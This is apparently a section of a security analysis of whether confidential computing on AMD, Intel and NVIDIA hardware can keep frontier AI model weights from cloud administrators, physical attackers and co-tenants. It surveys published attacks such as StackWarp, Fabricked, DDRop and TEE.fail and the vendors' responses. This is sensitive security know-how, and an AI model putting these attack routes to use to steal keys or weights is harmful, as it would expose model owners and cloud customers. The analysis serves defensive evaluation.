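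NVIDIA says its reference design can securely deploy "frontier models". The partners it names are mostly hardware, security and software companies, such as Dell, Cisco, Red Hat and Fortanix, and none is a leading model developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on the technology with cloud providers. Leading developers may use it without being named, because they have reasons to keep the details of their security private, as Clinton did in his reply to Habryka.

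## Does it hold against an administrator who controls the host software?

A host administrator who gets into the CPU enclave can take the weights, or the key to them, without attacking the GPU. Between January and November 2026, researchers published a series of software attacks that got past the protection on AMD's processors. AMD had fixes for most of the flaws before they became public.

### What the administrator controls

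The hypervisor decides when each virtual machine runs and on which processor core. According to *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026), it can also interrupt the virtual machine, read the processor's performance counters, and change the tables that map the machine's memory to physical memory.

An administrator may also control the UEFI (often still called the BIOS), the firmware that starts a server and configures its hardware before the operating system loads. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) point out in *FABRICKED* that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats both the hypervisor and the UEFI as hostile. The only low-level code trusted under that model is AMD's own firmware and its microcode, which controls how a processor carries out instructions.

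An administrator who controls the host software doesn't always control the UEFI firmware. Some server boards accept only firmware signed by the board's manufacturer, which would stop many individual administrators from changing it. Cloud providers often have their own custom boards, so a provider acting as a company could change the firmware much more easily.

SEV-SNP should protect the virtual machine's memory and registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots) even from an attacker with both kinds of control. The hardware checks each access against the reverse map table (RMP), which records who owns every 4-kilobyte page of memory and what they may do with it.

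The Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor inside the chip, sets up this table and signs the attestation reports. For each virtual machine, it also keeps an encrypted record that contains the measurement of the machine's software and shows whether the owner allows debugging. If debugging is allowed, the PSP decrypts the machine's memory on request from the hypervisor. Three of the attacks below worked by tampering with this record.

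### StackWarp

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the German research centre CISPA published StackWarp, which breaks the integrity guarantee that the host can't alter what the virtual machine does.

A running program keeps temporary values and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and the stack pointer marks the program's current position there. The researchers found an undocumented processor setting that let the hypervisor shift a virtual machine's stack pointer by a chosen amount. The program would then continue from the wrong place or use the wrong value. The attack worked only if the attacker controlled the hypervisor and the server had hyperthreading switched on, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

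The researchers tried this in four ways:

- They recovered an RSA private key. Of 100 attempts, 49 produced a faulty signature, and any one of these was enough to work out the whole key.
- They logged in through OpenSSH, a remote-login program, without the password in 7 of 10 attempts.
- They turned an ordinary user account into an administrator account in 16 of 20 attempts.
- They took control of the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system, in all 10 attempts.

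Failed attempts did not crash the virtual machine, so an attacker could simply try again.

Anyone who controls the guest's kernel can read the weights in its memory, so StackWarp is a plausible route to model weights, but the researchers did not demonstrate it against a model server. Each of their demonstrations relied on a program already running in the virtual machine, such as a login server, a signing service or code the attacker controlled. The stripped-down guest of a confidential container should give an attacker fewer such programs to use.

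They also did not forge an attestation report. They had no need to, because attestation does not detect interference after launch.

AMD's bulletin on the flaw (CVE-2025-29943), *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, lists Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips as affected. Zhang and colleagues also mark a Zen 2 server chip as vulnerable. AMD lists that series as unaffected, probably because its bulletin covers only SEV-SNP, which Zen 2 doesn't support. The researchers ran the same search on an Intel processor with TDX and found no comparable effect.

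### Fabricked

Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich attacked the PSP through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip that carries requests between its cores, memory and devices. The UEFI configures part of this network at startup. With control of the UEFI and the hypervisor, the researchers could misdirect the PSP's writes while it was setting up the RMP. The setup appeared to succeed, but the RMP still held whatever the attacker had put there.

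The researchers switched on debugging in a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, and could then read and write any of its memory, breaking both confidentiality and integrity. The attack took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials, and the victim could not detect it.

They also forged attestation by starting a modified virtual machine and replacing its measurement with that of an honest one. In every attempt, the PSP signed a report that matched the honest machine.

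A forged attestation report may be more useful to a weight thief than access to a running machine. The thief could start a different virtual machine that passes for the model owner's pod, instead of breaking into the pod itself. A key broker that trusted the report would then send the key to the thief.

Schlüter and colleagues tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, and had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4. AMD's bulletin *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on April 14, assigns CVE-2025-54510 to the flaw. AMD says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", but the bulletin also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips, so the older chips may also be vulnerable.

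### Staleus

The same group's next attack required control of only the hypervisor, so an administrator who can't change the UEFI could carry it out. In *STALEUS* (2026), Schlüter and Shinde describe a setting that determines whether the PSP takes account of the processor's caches. Caches hold recently used data, and the newest version of a value may exist only there until the processor copies it back to main memory. Changing the setting could cause the PSP and the processor cores to read different values at the same address.

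The researchers used this mismatch to create a false record for a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. The record allowed debugging, so they could read and write the machine's memory. They also inserted code into a guest and interfered with the random numbers that its programs use to make cryptographic keys. They didn't separately demonstrate forging an attestation report.

Staleus worked on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 server chip, but the researchers could not reproduce it on Zen 3. According to their web page, *Staleus* (2026), the attack does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no separate security processor like the PSP.

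In *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, published on June 9, AMD assigns CVE-2025-54509 and says that practical exploitation requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde say their attack is deterministic and succeeds every time. They and AMD may be describing different attacks. AMD mentions only the loss of recent updates to the guest's memory, which resembles the random-number attack, and it cites the researchers' report under a different title from the published paper. For the debugging attack, the researchers' account is more reliable because they published working code and tested it on two generations of chips.

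Fabricked and Staleus are two of several related attacks. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already demonstrated an attack on the same table that affected every AMD generation with SEV-SNP. *BREAKFAST* (2026) found another way to corrupt the PSP's memory accesses through the Infinity Fabric and concluded that AMD had a systemic problem there.

### Mior and Skyfall

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more attacks, which became public in November 2026. Mior, also from ETH Zurich, has much the same effect as Fabricked. It let the researchers read and change a virtual machine's memory, and make a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

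An attacker must control the hypervisor, the UEFI and a PCIe device such as a graphics card. In *Mior* (2026), the researchers redirected the PSP's reads and writes from main memory to the card. This left part of the RMP unprotected, but the PSP's startup checks still passed. A cloud provider can easily meet the device requirement because it chooses the hardware in its servers.

Mior is a different flaw from Fabricked, and fixing one does not fix the other. The team tested only the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially vulnerable but had no way to change the UEFI on those chips.

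Skyfall, an attack from ETH Zurich and Google, breaks confidentiality but does not let the attacker alter memory or forge reports. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can make a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves some of its saved state in the processor's cache, and then recover that data. The attack builds on timing flaws that AMD disclosed in July 2025. The project's website, *SKYFALL*, reports gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for those flaws and lists the new identifier, CVE-2026-40671.

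The team extracted register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine on an AMD EPYC server. To get the key, they had changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could find that moment with an existing technique for running a virtual machine one step at a time.

Skyfall may be as serious as the other attacks even though it leaks only small pieces of data. The provider already stores the encrypted weight file, so a thief who works there needs only the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so the output caps that RAND recommends would do little to stop it from leaking.

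### What a host can learn without breaking in

An administrator can also collect side-channel information while the enclave works as designed. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) describes a measurement toolset of the same name for Intel's TDX, which combines four techniques to trace which parts of its memory a confidential virtual machine uses. The host can follow these accesses by page and, more finely, by cache line, the 64-byte unit in which the processor moves data.

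The host sees the location of each access but not the data. What it can infer depends on the program. If a program looks up a secret number in a table, for instance, the position of the lookup reveals part of the number. The same would apply to software that looks up the words of a user's prompt.

Model weights are probably less exposed to this method than prompts. A conventional language model reads all its weights in the same order whatever their values, so the order reveals little about them, though it may reveal the model's structure, which a thief also needs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt determines which weights are read, so a trace could also reveal something about the prompt.

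AMD reviewed whether the TDXRay research affected its own products. It listed its server processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5 but said the paper introduced no new vulnerabilities in them. It considered all the techniques already known and "out-of-scope" under the published threat model for SEV-SNP. AMD advised software developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets and to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret.

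AMD has given similar answers to other researchers. In its response to *SNPeek*, a toolkit that measures such leaks on SEV-SNP, AMD again says the techniques are already known. In its response to PowerHooK, an attack that extracts parts of encryption keys from power measurements, AMD says the researchers found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

AMD's position is consistent, and no chip maker could hide every trace of a computation from the software that schedules it. But that position makes the model's owner responsible for a large amount of code. Cryptographic software routinely uses constant-time code, which helps protect the key that decrypts the weights. Checking a whole inference program and its libraries for timing leaks is much harder.

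#### HyperTheft and ciphertext hiding

HyperTheft (2024) was an early attack aimed directly at model weights. Schlüter and colleagues list it among attacks that exploit a host's ability to see encrypted memory, along with CipherSteal, which targeted users' inputs to neural networks.

SEV-SNP always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. An administrator who can read the ciphertext through the host can therefore tell when a value changes and when an earlier value comes back. During a computation, these repetitions can reveal something about the numbers, even though the administrator never decrypts them.

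AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. This removes the information HyperTheft depended on, but it does not stop an attacker who can make the PSP decrypt the memory. Both of Mior's demonstrations worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

HyperTheft is also less of a threat to a large model on confidential GPUs than to a model that runs entirely on CPUs, because the GPU model's weights pass through CPU memory only briefly, while the service starts.

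### How well patches answer these attacks

Defenders of confidential computing can point out that AMD usually released fixes before an attack became public, as the table shows for the server processors.

| Attack | Control needed | Processors | Forged attestation report? | AMD's fixes | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | No | By July 14, 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
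| Fabricked | Hypervisor and UEFI | Shown on Zen 5; fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Yes | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Not demonstrated | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 untested | Yes | Security firmware August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |
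| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Shown on EPYC server chips | No | Microcode August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 |

AMD released fixes for StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus, mostly to server makers, four to six months before publication. The server makers then had to prepare updates, and the cloud providers had to install them.

A model owner can check that this has happened without relying on the provider's word, because SEV-SNP's attestation report includes version numbers for AMD's firmware and microcode. AMD has published the minimum versions that fix StackWarp and Fabricked. It says customers can also use the report to check for a fix to CVE-2024-56161, an earlier flaw that could let an administrator load malicious microcode. The owner can add these minimum versions to the key broker's policy.

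This check should remain useful even against attacks that forge attestation. Fabricked and Mior replaced the measurement of the virtual machine's software, but neither showed that a server with old firmware could pass as one with new firmware. Once AMD has released a fix, an owner who requires it can therefore exclude vulnerable servers, but may have none to rent until the provider updates its fleet.

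AMD's bulletins have not always given owners the version numbers they need to check for a fix. AMD added the numbers for StackWarp on February 27, 2026, six weeks after it announced the flaw, and its bulletin on Staleus lists none. The fixes for Staleus and Fabricked came out in the same platform releases, so a server that shows the required version for Fabricked may well have both. But AMD does not say that this version proves the Staleus fix is in place.

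AMD's severity scores could also mislead a model owner. On a 10-point scale, AMD gave StackWarp 3.2 (4.6 under a newer version of the scale), Fabricked 5.9 and Staleus 4.0. The scores count only damage to integrity, not confidentiality, although the researchers obtained a private key with StackWarp and read a virtual machine's memory with the other two. The scale also lowers a score when the attacker needs administrator rights. That makes sense for most software, but here the administrator is the attacker the product should stop. A provider that installs patches in order of severity could install the fixes for these attacks last.

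### Before the patch

Attestation can't reveal an undisclosed flaw. Zhang and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp on March 24, 2025, and microcode fixes for all affected server chips were available 112 days later. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked on August 3, 2025, and the first fix came 115 days later. During those months, a fully updated server could pass every check an owner knew to make and still be open to attack.

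The flaw was probably exploitable long before researchers reported it. The Zen 4 chip used in the Staleus experiments came out in November 2022, and AMD released its fix for that generation in December 2025. If the flaw was there from the start, anyone who discovered it had about three years to use it against fully attested virtual machines.

Schlüter and Shinde call it "highly probable" that other settings could also interfere with the PSP in exploitable ways. They counted 10.2 million active registers in the Zen 4 chip's configuration network and 8.6 million in the Zen 5 chip's. Outsiders can't easily test them, because a wrong value often crashes the server and a restart takes about five minutes. If every attempt caused a crash, testing one of the network's 4,096 sections would take two and a half years, or 80 years if the researchers tested each bit separately. AMD could search much faster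 with its internal documentation, as could anyone who stole it.

Moving to Intel would avoid the specific AMD flaws, but there is less public evidence about how well TDX would withstand the same scrutiny. Schlüter and colleagues could not examine Intel's equivalent checks because they are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review in which Google's Project Zero found no weakness in how TDX handles a hostile UEFI but named the lack of specifications and source code as a problem. AMD publishes more of its code, which helped the ETH Zurich researchers find the flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Intel and AMD announced more than 200 vulnerabilities between them in November 2026, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, with some fixes still pending.

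All these demonstrations took place in laboratories. Schlüter and colleagues did not try Fabricked on a rented cloud server, partly because they might have permanently damaged it and partly because providers don't let customers replace the firmware. That restriction does not protect customers from the provider, which already has the control that the researchers got by choosing a board with replaceable firmware. The lack of known thefts is only weak reassurance, because RAND's experts said that most advanced state attacks never become public.

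Even so, the protection makes theft by an administrator considerably harder. On an up-to-date server, the administrator needs a flaw that AMD hasn't fixed and the skill to exploit it. This should stop most administrators acting alone. A state, or a provider whose leadership had decided to steal the weights, could have the resources to keep looking for such a flaw until it found one.

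## Does it hold against someone who can touch the server?

Someone who can open the server can exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt their memory, without needing an unpatched software flaw. Chip makers have documented this weakness for years and can't remove it with an update. Since September 2025, researchers have exploited it with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the signals.

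### What memory encryption lost at cloud scale

Intel's first SGX enclaves ran on desktop and laptop chips, and their memory encryption had two properties that server processors now lack.

One was randomised encryption, in which the same data produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes it. Intel and AMD servers instead use deterministic encryption, which produces the repeating ciphertexts that HyperTheft exploited. Suppose a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at one address, where "yes" encrypts to 7F3A and "no" to C209. Someone who records 7F3A, C209, 7F3A on the way to memory learns that the answer changed and then changed back. If they can work out the answer at any one of those moments, they know all three without the key.

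The other property was freshness, meaning proof that data is current. Suppose the program changes its answer from "yes" to "no", but an attacker stops the new value from reaching memory. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the program reads "yes". *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

The early chips used counters to provide both properties. Each piece of protected memory had a counter that went up with every write, and the processor used its value in the encryption. An attacker could have rolled back the counters too, so a second layer of counters protected them, and so on up to a top layer inside the processor.

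This tree of counters did not suit servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first released by Intel in 2021) that each added layer multiplies the protected memory by eight. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that protected memory rose from 512 megabytes on desktop chips to 1 terabyte on server chips, a factor of about 2,000. That would take four more layers (8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096). The processor has to fetch values from several layers to check one piece of data, which slows it down, and the counters take up memory that the provider has paid for. One reason Intel needed so much protected memory was that customers had begun to put whole containerised applications into enclaves.

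Intel therefore removed the tree, which left only a small delay on each memory access. According to Johnson and colleagues, the new design protected neither integrity nor freshness against attacks on the hardware. It kept data confidential only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, such as a thief who takes the memory out of a server. An attacker with an interposer sees the ciphertext repeatedly while the server runs, so the design did not keep data confidential from them.

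### Four attacks in a year

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. Most of the newest confidential virtual machines run on DDR5.

| Attack | Public | Memory | Cost of parts | Affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Reached protected memory by manipulating signals |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
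| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted keys and forged attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Replayed old data; forged attestation on TDX |

#### Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with colleagues at the University of Birmingham. Their earlier attack, BadRAM, broke SEV-SNP's attestation with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025, *BadRAM*). Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM got past these by altering the signals between the processor and its memory, which gave the researchers access to areas that should have been closed to them.

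In WireTap, a passive attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the repeating ciphertext to recover the key that an Intel server uses to sign SGX attestation reports (SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). Someone with this key can pass off an ordinary computer as genuine SGX hardware and read whatever the customer sends to it. In The Hacker News' *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX* (2025), the researchers describe WireTap and Battering RAM as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaches confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly integrity.

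Repeating ciphertext can expose a key even when the program is written to avoid leaking it. Cryptographic software often handles a secret number a few bits at a time and fetches an entry from a small table for each group of bits. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries, and an observer who can recognise the ciphertext of each entry learns four bits of the secret with every fetch. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because it hides differences in timing and access patterns but still writes the same values to memory.

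#### TEE.fail

TEE.fail showed that newer servers were vulnerable too, within weeks of the two 2025 attacks on DDR4. Chuang and colleagues, who include members of the WireTap team, built its interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000.

The researchers extracted the key that Intel certifies as proof of a server's identity from a machine that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. With that key they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. They also extracted a private key directly from an enclave run by Secret, a blockchain network, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the network's data. A safer attestation system would therefore not be enough, because the key that decrypts a model's weights also has to sit in an enclave's memory, at least while the service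 starts.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not help, because it stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading it off the memory wires.

#### DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail read data, whereas DDRop blocks writes to memory, so the processor accepts old data as new. De Meulemeester and colleagues spent $159 on parts, not counting labour and development. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop's works at full speed.

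The researchers used dropped writes on Intel TDX to gain control over which parts of memory a virtual machine could reach. They demonstrated two consequences:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The victim's attestation status did not change.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report for the impostor.

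A weight thief could use either result. The first would expose the decryption key and any weights still in the CPU enclave. The second could cause a key broker to send the key to the thief's own machine, as with the Fabricked and Mior attacks on AMD.

TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which would have prevented the first attack but not the second. In this mode, the processor stores a short code with each 64-byte line of memory and checks it when reading the line. The check detects most alterations, but an attacker can still restore old data along with its old code, because the two match. The codes also take up space that the server would otherwise use to correct memory errors, as Intel (2026) acknowledges, so a provider that turns the mode on gives up some reliability.

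DDRop also interferes with virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read from it.

#### What a thief could reach

None of these interposers reaches the memory inside a data centre GPU's package, where a large model's weights stay while it answers requests. The weights do pass through CPU memory when the service starts, but TEE.fail's equipment could record only one memory channel, and Intel requires at least 16 on a DDR5 server to enable TDX. Recording a two-terabyte model that way would be impractical, so the key is the better target, as it was for Skyfall.

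### A genuine GPU report from the wrong machine

NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a CPU enclave, and Chuang and colleagues used this to defeat GPU attestation as well. They took a valid GPU report from a different computer and presented it as their own, without breaking into a GPU or extracting NVIDIA's keys.

The model owner relies on the CPU enclave to show that the GPU that produced a report is attached to the virtual machine that will receive the weights. If the CPU's report is false, the owner has no evidence that they are connected, and the real GPU could be in another building.

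The researchers tested this with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They attacked two applications built on it, a service for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no hardware protection.

A model owner in the same position would receive two valid reports, and the key broker would release the key. The weights would then be decrypted in memory that anyone who controlled the machine could copy. The broker's records would show a normal launch, so an auditor who relied on them in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's policy would find nothing wrong.

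An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one server can sign false reports for software on any machine. They could buy a server and extract its key in private, without entering the provider's building. A key broker that accepts every genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would accept these reports.

NVIDIA promises in its white paper to withstand the kind of interposer that TEE.fail used. The company's threat model is therefore more accurate than the white paper, because it excludes physical attacks.

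### "Out of scope"

AMD and Intel both responded to TEE.fail on October 28, 2025. AMD confirmed in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack had succeeded but said it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected and leaves the company's earlier "out of scope" statement unchanged. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM in much the same way, though Intel also urged customers to protect their machines physically (SecurityWeek).

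Both companies stated this exclusion in advance. AMD refers to a table in its original technical paper on SEV-SNP, and Intel listed the missing protections in 2021. Intel's technical paper of April 2026 rates protection from physical attackers as "partial" for confidentiality and absent for replay, even with cryptographic integrity turned on. DDRop, which became public five months later, exploited that gap.

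Customers may still expect more, partly because the Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model includes basic physical attacks. An expert quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says it is hard for customers to know what they are buying, and is surprised that Intel and AMD exclude these attacks. The article also collects companies' claims about what enclaves protect, such as Cloudflare's statement that it uses AMD's memory encryption to protect data if someone steals a server. That claim is more defensible than it may look, because the thief usually sees the ciphertext only once.

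The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the exclusion of physical attacks, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader, replied under the post that the main benefits of enclaves are protection from malicious software on the same machine and proof of what is running. He thought it unrealistic to expect a processor to protect a whole system from every physical threat.

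Stubbs describes the products more accurately than Schneier, who describes what a customer is likely to understand by a promise to keep out the cloud provider. For frontier model weights, Schneier's view fits RAND's conditions better, because a CPU enclave whose maker treats physical attacks as out of scope fails the requirement for SL4 and is not the tamperproof device that RAND wants for SL5.

### Guards who work for the provider

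Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that servers stand in data centres with guards, cameras and access logs. Chuang and colleagues accept that the makers designed server enclaves for such buildings, relying on the operator for physical security.

An outsider would have to get past these measures. Physical access to the server also isn't enough for TEE.fail or DDRop, which require control of the host's software too. A technician who replaces faulty parts may not have that control. If a provider keeps hardware repair and software administration separate, at least two people would have to work together, or one would have to steal the other's access.

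But the guards, cameras and logs belong to the provider, the party the enclave is meant to keep out. Habryka's scenario, in which a provider's leadership lets its own espionage team in, no longer requires expensive equipment.

Even honest guards may not prevent a physical attack, because they will let in a memory module that someone tampered with before delivery. DDRop needs brief physical access only once, after which the attacker can do everything through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues name three ways to get that access: a rogue technician, administrator or contractor; tampering while the hardware is in transit; and a legal order. KU Leuven also mentions large-scale government surveillance and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

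Some model owners, such as those who use NVIDIA's reference design to run a model on a customer's servers, can't rely on a data centre's guards. Many blockchain projects are in a similar position, because anyone with a valid attestation report can join from anywhere. Several of TEE.fail's demonstrations targeted these projects.

A model owner could rely less on the provider by renting a separate room and putting its own cameras and guards there. RAND already requires at least a separate room at SL4. The added security would make an interposer much harder to install, but it costs far more than renting a pod in a public cloud. It also protects the weights only by keeping people away from the enclave, which would be no more resistant to someone who reached it.

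### Stronger memory encryption

The most direct remedy would be to bring back randomised encryption and freshness at server scale. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption in current processors, so this would take new chips. Checking firmware versions through attestation works well against the software attacks on AMD, but it doesn't help an owner here because there is no patched version to require.

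Researchers have proposed designs for such chips. *SecScale* (2024) would let the processor use data while still checking that the data is current, which hides much of the delay. It replaces the single tree of counters with many smaller structures and, by its own measurements, is 10% faster than the nearest alternative. It also reports that no other design from the previous three years combined server scale with replay protection. But De Meulemeester and Wilke describe strong memory encryption as "abandoned by Intel, AMD, and Arm".

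Software can make up for part of the loss by adding a value that changes with every write, so that the ciphertext no longer repeats. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just gives the attacker a longer list of ciphertexts to learn. *Obelix* (2025), a study of software defences against side channels, describes placing a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data. A ciphertext could then repeat only after 2⁶⁴ writes, but the data would take up twice as much memory.

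For a 32-byte key, that means a trivial 64 bytes, but a 400-gigabyte model would need 800 gigabytes. A model owner could therefore protect its keys and cryptographic code this way, though probably not the weights. The method also doesn't provide freshness, so it wouldn't stop DDRop. And the owner can't rewrite the program that holds a server's attestation key, because Intel supplies and signs it.

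### Memory inside the package and tamper detection

Another option is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed connection for an interposer. Data centre GPUs already do this. De Meulemeester and Wilke list it as a sound remedy for CPUs but note that it limits memory capacity and flexibility. Soldering ordinary memory to the board would give weaker protection. Readers of Schneier's post pointed out that an attacker could still clip a device onto the pins, and that there is no good way to prove through attestation that the memory is soldered.

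A server with tamper detection would respond, for instance by erasing its keys, when someone opens it or interferes with its chips. Hardware security modules already work this way, and Stubbs suggests that protecting a whole server would require similar mechanisms. The AI accelerators in the SL5 draft and the proposed "secure weight module" would also have tamper detection, but both are still plans.

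AMD has started to build tamper resistance into some of its chips, including protection for the back of the chip, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026). This apparently applies to AMD's Versal line of adaptable chips, not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines. Protecting the chip also wouldn't by itself protect the connection to separate memory modules, where all four interposers operate.

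### Proof of where the server is

The remedy closest to deployment is to check where the server is, which requires no change to the hardware. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have begun to require evidence that a server is in a recognised data centre. A stricter check would use a list of individual processors that someone has confirmed are in secure places. The key broker would refuse any other processor, even if its attestation appeared valid.

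Such a list would stop a thief from using an attestation key stolen from a privately bought server. The key would have to come from a listed processor, so the thief would need to get into the data centre. Model owners could adopt a list sooner than new chips. Keeping one would be easier for a large developer that rents whole rooms of servers for months than for a customer whose pods move between machines.

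It would not keep out people who have access to the listed processors. Someone also has to confirm where each processor is and that nobody has since moved it or attached anything to it. If the provider does this, the model owner is again relying on the provider's word. An independent inspector would be better, but would need regular access to the provider's buildings, and someone could still install an interposer in minutes between visits.

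## Does it hold against other customers on the same hardware?

A co-tenant has only an ordinary customer account and whatever hardware the provider lets it share with the model owner. Since 2025, researchers have used that access to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. They have also found a flaw that could let one customer of a shared AI service reach every other customer's models. None of the attacks described below copied a large model's weights, but a stolen key could be enough to decrypt them.

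### What customers share

Two customers may run virtual machines on the same processor, use parts of the same GPU, or have separate GPUs in one server. They may share only the NVLink connections between GPUs or the data centre's network. If they share only the building, a co-tenant is no better able to steal the weights than any other outsider.

A co-tenant confined to its own virtual machine lacks the hypervisor's control over its neighbours, so it cannot carry out attacks such as Staleus and Skyfall. It also has to be on the same server as its target, which the provider assigns.

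A co-tenant escapes when it breaks out of its container or virtual machine and gains control of the host's software. It then has the powers of a host administrator and can copy the memory of any customer without an enclave. It still can't read an enclave's memory unless it exploits a flaw in the processor's protection.

An enclave is more likely to hold against an escaped co-tenant than against a dishonest provider. The co-tenant can't attach an interposer, and it may not be able to make the UEFI firmware changes that both Fabricked and Mior require. It also has to hide from the provider, which in this case is trying to keep it out.

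### Leaks through a shared processor

To save time, processors guess which instructions come next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the data remain in its caches. Attacks that recover these traces have been public since researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown in 2018. Many people doubted that these attacks would work on a busy commercial cloud.

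*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, mostly at VU Amsterdam, showed that one cloud customer could still read another's data through L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a flaw in older Intel processors that exposes whatever is in a core's innermost cache. Cloud providers had responded to the flaw by clearing that cache between customers and keeping different customers off the same core. The researchers got around both measures by using a second flaw, thought to be harmless, to make the hypervisor itself load another customer's data into the cache. They called the combination L1TF Reloaded.

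On Google's cloud, researchers at the VUSec laboratory recovered the complete private key of a web server in another virtual machine in 25 of 28 attempts, taking 14.2 hours on average. When they kept the server busy with other work, all ten attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average. They had no inside information about Google's software, and neither Google's nor Amazon's monitoring detected their months of testing. According to VUSec, the attack could also reveal which other customers shared the hardware and which programs they were running.

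The researchers had the providers' permission and attacked only their own virtual machines, on servers they had rented whole. Unlike a real thief, they didn't have to get a virtual machine placed on the same server as a chosen victim's.

On Amazon's cloud, the same method leaked only non-sensitive data from the host, because Amazon keeps customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, a post on Amazon's security blog, that customers' data on the company's Nitro system is not at risk. Hertogh and colleagues confirmed the main part of this defence but did not check whether data could leak from other places, such as input and output buffers. Amazon sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop.

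Both companies have since patched the second flaw. Google also added a defence that keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's normal view. It paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given.

The attack read about one byte per second, so stealing a 400-gigabyte model would take more than 12,000 years. But once the researchers had found the web server's 256-byte key, reading it took only about 24 minutes. A typical key for encrypted weights is 32 bytes long.

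A confidential virtual machine would have avoided L1TF Reloaded, though partly because it needs newer hardware. The affected Intel processors are older than TDX, so a customer who requires TDX can't end up on one. Intel's earlier SGX enclaves did run on such processors, and the original L1TF attack broke into them. Hertogh and colleagues warn that researchers keep finding similar flaws, including one in AMD processors in 2025. An enclave doesn't necessarily stop this kind of leak, because the processor must hold data in readable form while working on it.

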